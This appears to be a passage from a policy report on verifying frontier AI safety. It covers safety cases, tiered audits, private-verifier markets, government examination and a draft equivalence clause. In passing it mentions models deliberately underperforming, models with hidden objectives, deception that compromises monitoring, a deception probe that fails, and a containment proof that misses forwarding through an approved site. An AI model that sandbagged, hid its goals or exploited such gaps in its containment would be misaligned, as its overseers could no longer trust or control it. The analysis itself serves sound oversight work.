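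Developers could game this rule by choosing a claim that is true but too narrow to be useful, or by leaving its terms vague, as DeepMind did with "severe harm". The regulator would therefore need to specify which system, uses and harms the case must cover and how much risk is acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu accept test-based safety cases for bounded claims but not for claims about hidden objectives, because a better-structured argument does not change what a test can show.

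### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has checked independently, and so how far others can rely on the result. The costs below are their own estimates and are very uncertain. The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | What the auditor gets and does | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
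|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Prompts several versions of the model and reads some internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Sees some model internals, logs, safety cases and decision records, interviews staff and repeats some company tests, over several months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
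| AAL-3, high | Has full access to models and training data, studies their internals and monitors the company for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Several teams inspect hardware, tamper-evident records and facilities, sometimes without notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

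Audits at higher levels use more varied evidence. An AAL-1 audit consists largely of tests. AAL-2 auditors also use the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and check that the model they examined is the one the company has released. A law that required AAL-2 would broaden the evidence without specifying a technique. But the levels depend on access and scrutiny, so a developer would not reach a higher one just by producing a better kind of evidence, such as a proof about its containment software.

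Brundage and colleagues make only general recommendations about which companies need which level, and they do not draft a statute. They suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body would inspect AI auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from poor performers, and the government would approve its standards.

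The price is modest for companies of this size, but an auditor's independence is harder to secure. In other fields, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each at 10%, and ten developers might be most of the industry.

Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards lead to box-ticking and that loose ones encourage "opinion shopping", in which companies look for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Several members of the group work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

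### Private verifiers that compete for customers

The most ambitious proposal would create a market in methods. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) develop their 2019 proposal that a government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcome.

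Their example from facial recognition shows how this could allow several kinds of evidence. Seven private regulators aim to ensure that the technology treats demographic groups fairly. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company can then choose a regulator based on where it wants to sell.

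Hadfield and Clark also apply the scheme to biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, and a government expert group would decide whether that company's work justified high confidence that a model would not help non-state groups make certain toxins. This version would still entrench testing, because the licence is for red-teaming. A licence to provide assurance about biological misuse would let firms compete by using other methods.

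The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome. Officials can count self-driving car accidents under each private regulator, but they cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company was careless. The expert group would have to judge the companies' methods instead, so the government would need much of the technical expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every case.

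Developers could also choose the least demanding regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits and a credible threat to revoke licences, and suggest that governments might limit each private regulator's market share. With ten developers and a limit of 30%, there would be at least four private regulators with two or three customers each. A regulator that lost one customer would lose a third or more of its business, and a government might hesitate to close one of only four. Such a small market may also attract few new regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, raises the possibility that existing institutions would divide the market between them. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

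*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifying body could withdraw this protection. California's SB 813, as enacted, gives no such immunity. Offering immunity would attract more developers to new methods, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient body more valuable. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that mandates without sound institutional design could leave oversight open to industry capture.

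### Assurance run by the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would leave the most important judgements to a federal regulator, which would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. The plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

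Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The government would never delegate the second judgement. It could share the first with private verifiers, but only after certifying that enough capable ones existed:

1. At first, the government conducts every examination.
2. Later, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer both examine each area of risk.
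3. Finally, two verifiers do so, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

The government would still carry out some examinations in every area to keep its staff skilled. Developers' fees would pass through a public fund, and a large difference between two examinations would lead to a review. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Together, these rules would make it much harder than in a pure market to profit from choosing a lenient verifier.

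ARI's plan would change the evidence itself much less. A developer's framework would have to include descriptions of specific capability tests and red-teaming, an explanation of why they were sufficient, and thresholds based on model behaviour or evaluation results. The explanation would provide some of the scrutiny that Barnett and Thiergart want. But a developer with strong evidence from a model's internals would still need behavioural thresholds.

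ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard when safety science improved, as long as the public was no less safe, which could let developers use a better method. But if a developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum for everyone, and this might discourage developers from demonstrating expensive safeguards. The plan needs dedicated public funding and special hiring powers, but ARI doesn't estimate the cost. ARI expects the number of examinations to strain the government more than any lack of competence.

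### The case for a common test

The advantage of a fixed test over all these proposals is that people can easily check the result. A Chinese standard for generative AI, which Hadfield and Clark describe, requires developers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a sample of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. An official can repeat the test without understanding how the model works, and a developer knows what it has to achieve. The test is crude, since a model could pass while answering one dangerous question in 20, but any dispute about the result would be settled quickly.

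A law that accepts several methods makes it easier for developers to hide a bad result. Suppose the law accepts five methods, and each wrongly clears an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a developer that tries all five and submits only the most favourable result will get an unsafe model through 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The regulator could prevent most of this by making developers register their method in advance and disclose every attempt.

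Even with registration, an official could not easily tell which model is safest if one developer submitted a test score, another a proof and a third the results of a probe. The regulator would also need specialists in each method, and a small agency might trust evidence it did not understand. These are good reasons to keep a common set of capability tests for all developers, and to allow substitutes only for claims where the usual test adds little.

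### Equivalence with a procedure and a deadline

An equivalence clause for evaluations, like the EU Code's rule on security measures, could allow such substitutes one claim at a time. Permission alone would probably not be enough, since formal methods became a routine option in aviation only once there were agreed criteria for judging them. A useful clause would therefore specify what an applicant must show, who decides and how soon.

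Fixed review dates would deal with required tests that are no longer useful but that nobody has applied to replace. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews of each part before then. Nine years is a long time in AI, and an expiry date could remove good rules along with bad ones if Congress failed to act. Reviewing the accepted methods every two years, as the chairs of the EU's Code suggested for the whole Code, would be safer and faster.

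Neither measure would help a method that is not yet ready to submit. Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and companies to fund research and early trials of the techniques that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require. A public funder could also pay for shared collections of models with known faults, so that every new method could be tested on the same models. The funder should be separate from the regulator, which might otherwise be reluctant to reject a method it had paid to develop.

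### A model clause

The following draft combines an equivalence rule with a duty to state what each piece of evidence supports:

> (1) A developer that relies on any evidence of safety must state the exact claim it supports, the assumptions behind it and the known ways it can mislead. (2) The regulator must accept a new method in place of all or part of a required evaluation if the developer shows that it supports the same claim at least as well. (3) The developer must register the method before using it and disclose every result. A reviewer chosen by the regulator must reproduce the results and try to make the method fail. (4) The regulator must decide within 90 days and publish its reasons. The required evaluation remains due until the regulator accepts the new method. (5) Acceptance ends after one year, or sooner if the system changes in a way that affects the claim.

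In the EU, the clause could change the Code's rules on evaluations but not the Act's own testing duties.

Suppose a developer proves that the gateway between its model and the internet blocks every connection except those to approved sites. The usual evaluation consists of thousands of attempts to connect to other sites. A reviewer checks the proof, reads the specification and confirms that the program in use is the one in the proof, but then finds that an approved site can forward messages elsewhere. The proof is still sound, but it covers only direct connections. The developer can stop testing those and must keep testing indirect ones.

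**A misleading probe result.** Another developer offers a probe for deception that scores 0.97 on new examples, above the minimum of 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu suggest. But nearly all the deceptive examples mention a secret, and the probe has learned to detect talk of secrets. The reviewer collects 100 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones. Half the replies in each group mention a secret. The probe flags 50 replies in each group, which is no better than chance, so the regulator rejects it.

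This works only because the reviewer thought of secrets. A reviewer who didn't might have approved the probe, and the developer would then have dropped a better test. For methods that nobody fully understands, the regulator could require a trial period in which the developer uses both the new method and the usual tests. Paying for both is reasonable for the first developer to use a probe, but it would be wasteful when the new method is a proof that anyone can check.

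A third developer submits an ordinary evaluation report, which says that its model refused all 300 requests for help with biological weapons. Only the first paragraph of the clause applies, because the method is not new. The developer must state that the result supports a failure rate below about 1% for similar requests, assuming that the 300 were independent. The developer can use the report to meet a duty to show that refusals are that reliable, but not to support a claim that the model has no hidden objective or that it would be harmless after someone retrained it.

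Without the first paragraph, developers would have to declare the weaknesses of a new method but not those of the usual tests. Even with it, only the new method has to pass review by someone trying to make it fail. Lawmakers could remove this remaining advantage of the usual tests by sending a random sample of ordinary evaluation reports to the same reviewers, which would cost less than reviewing them all.
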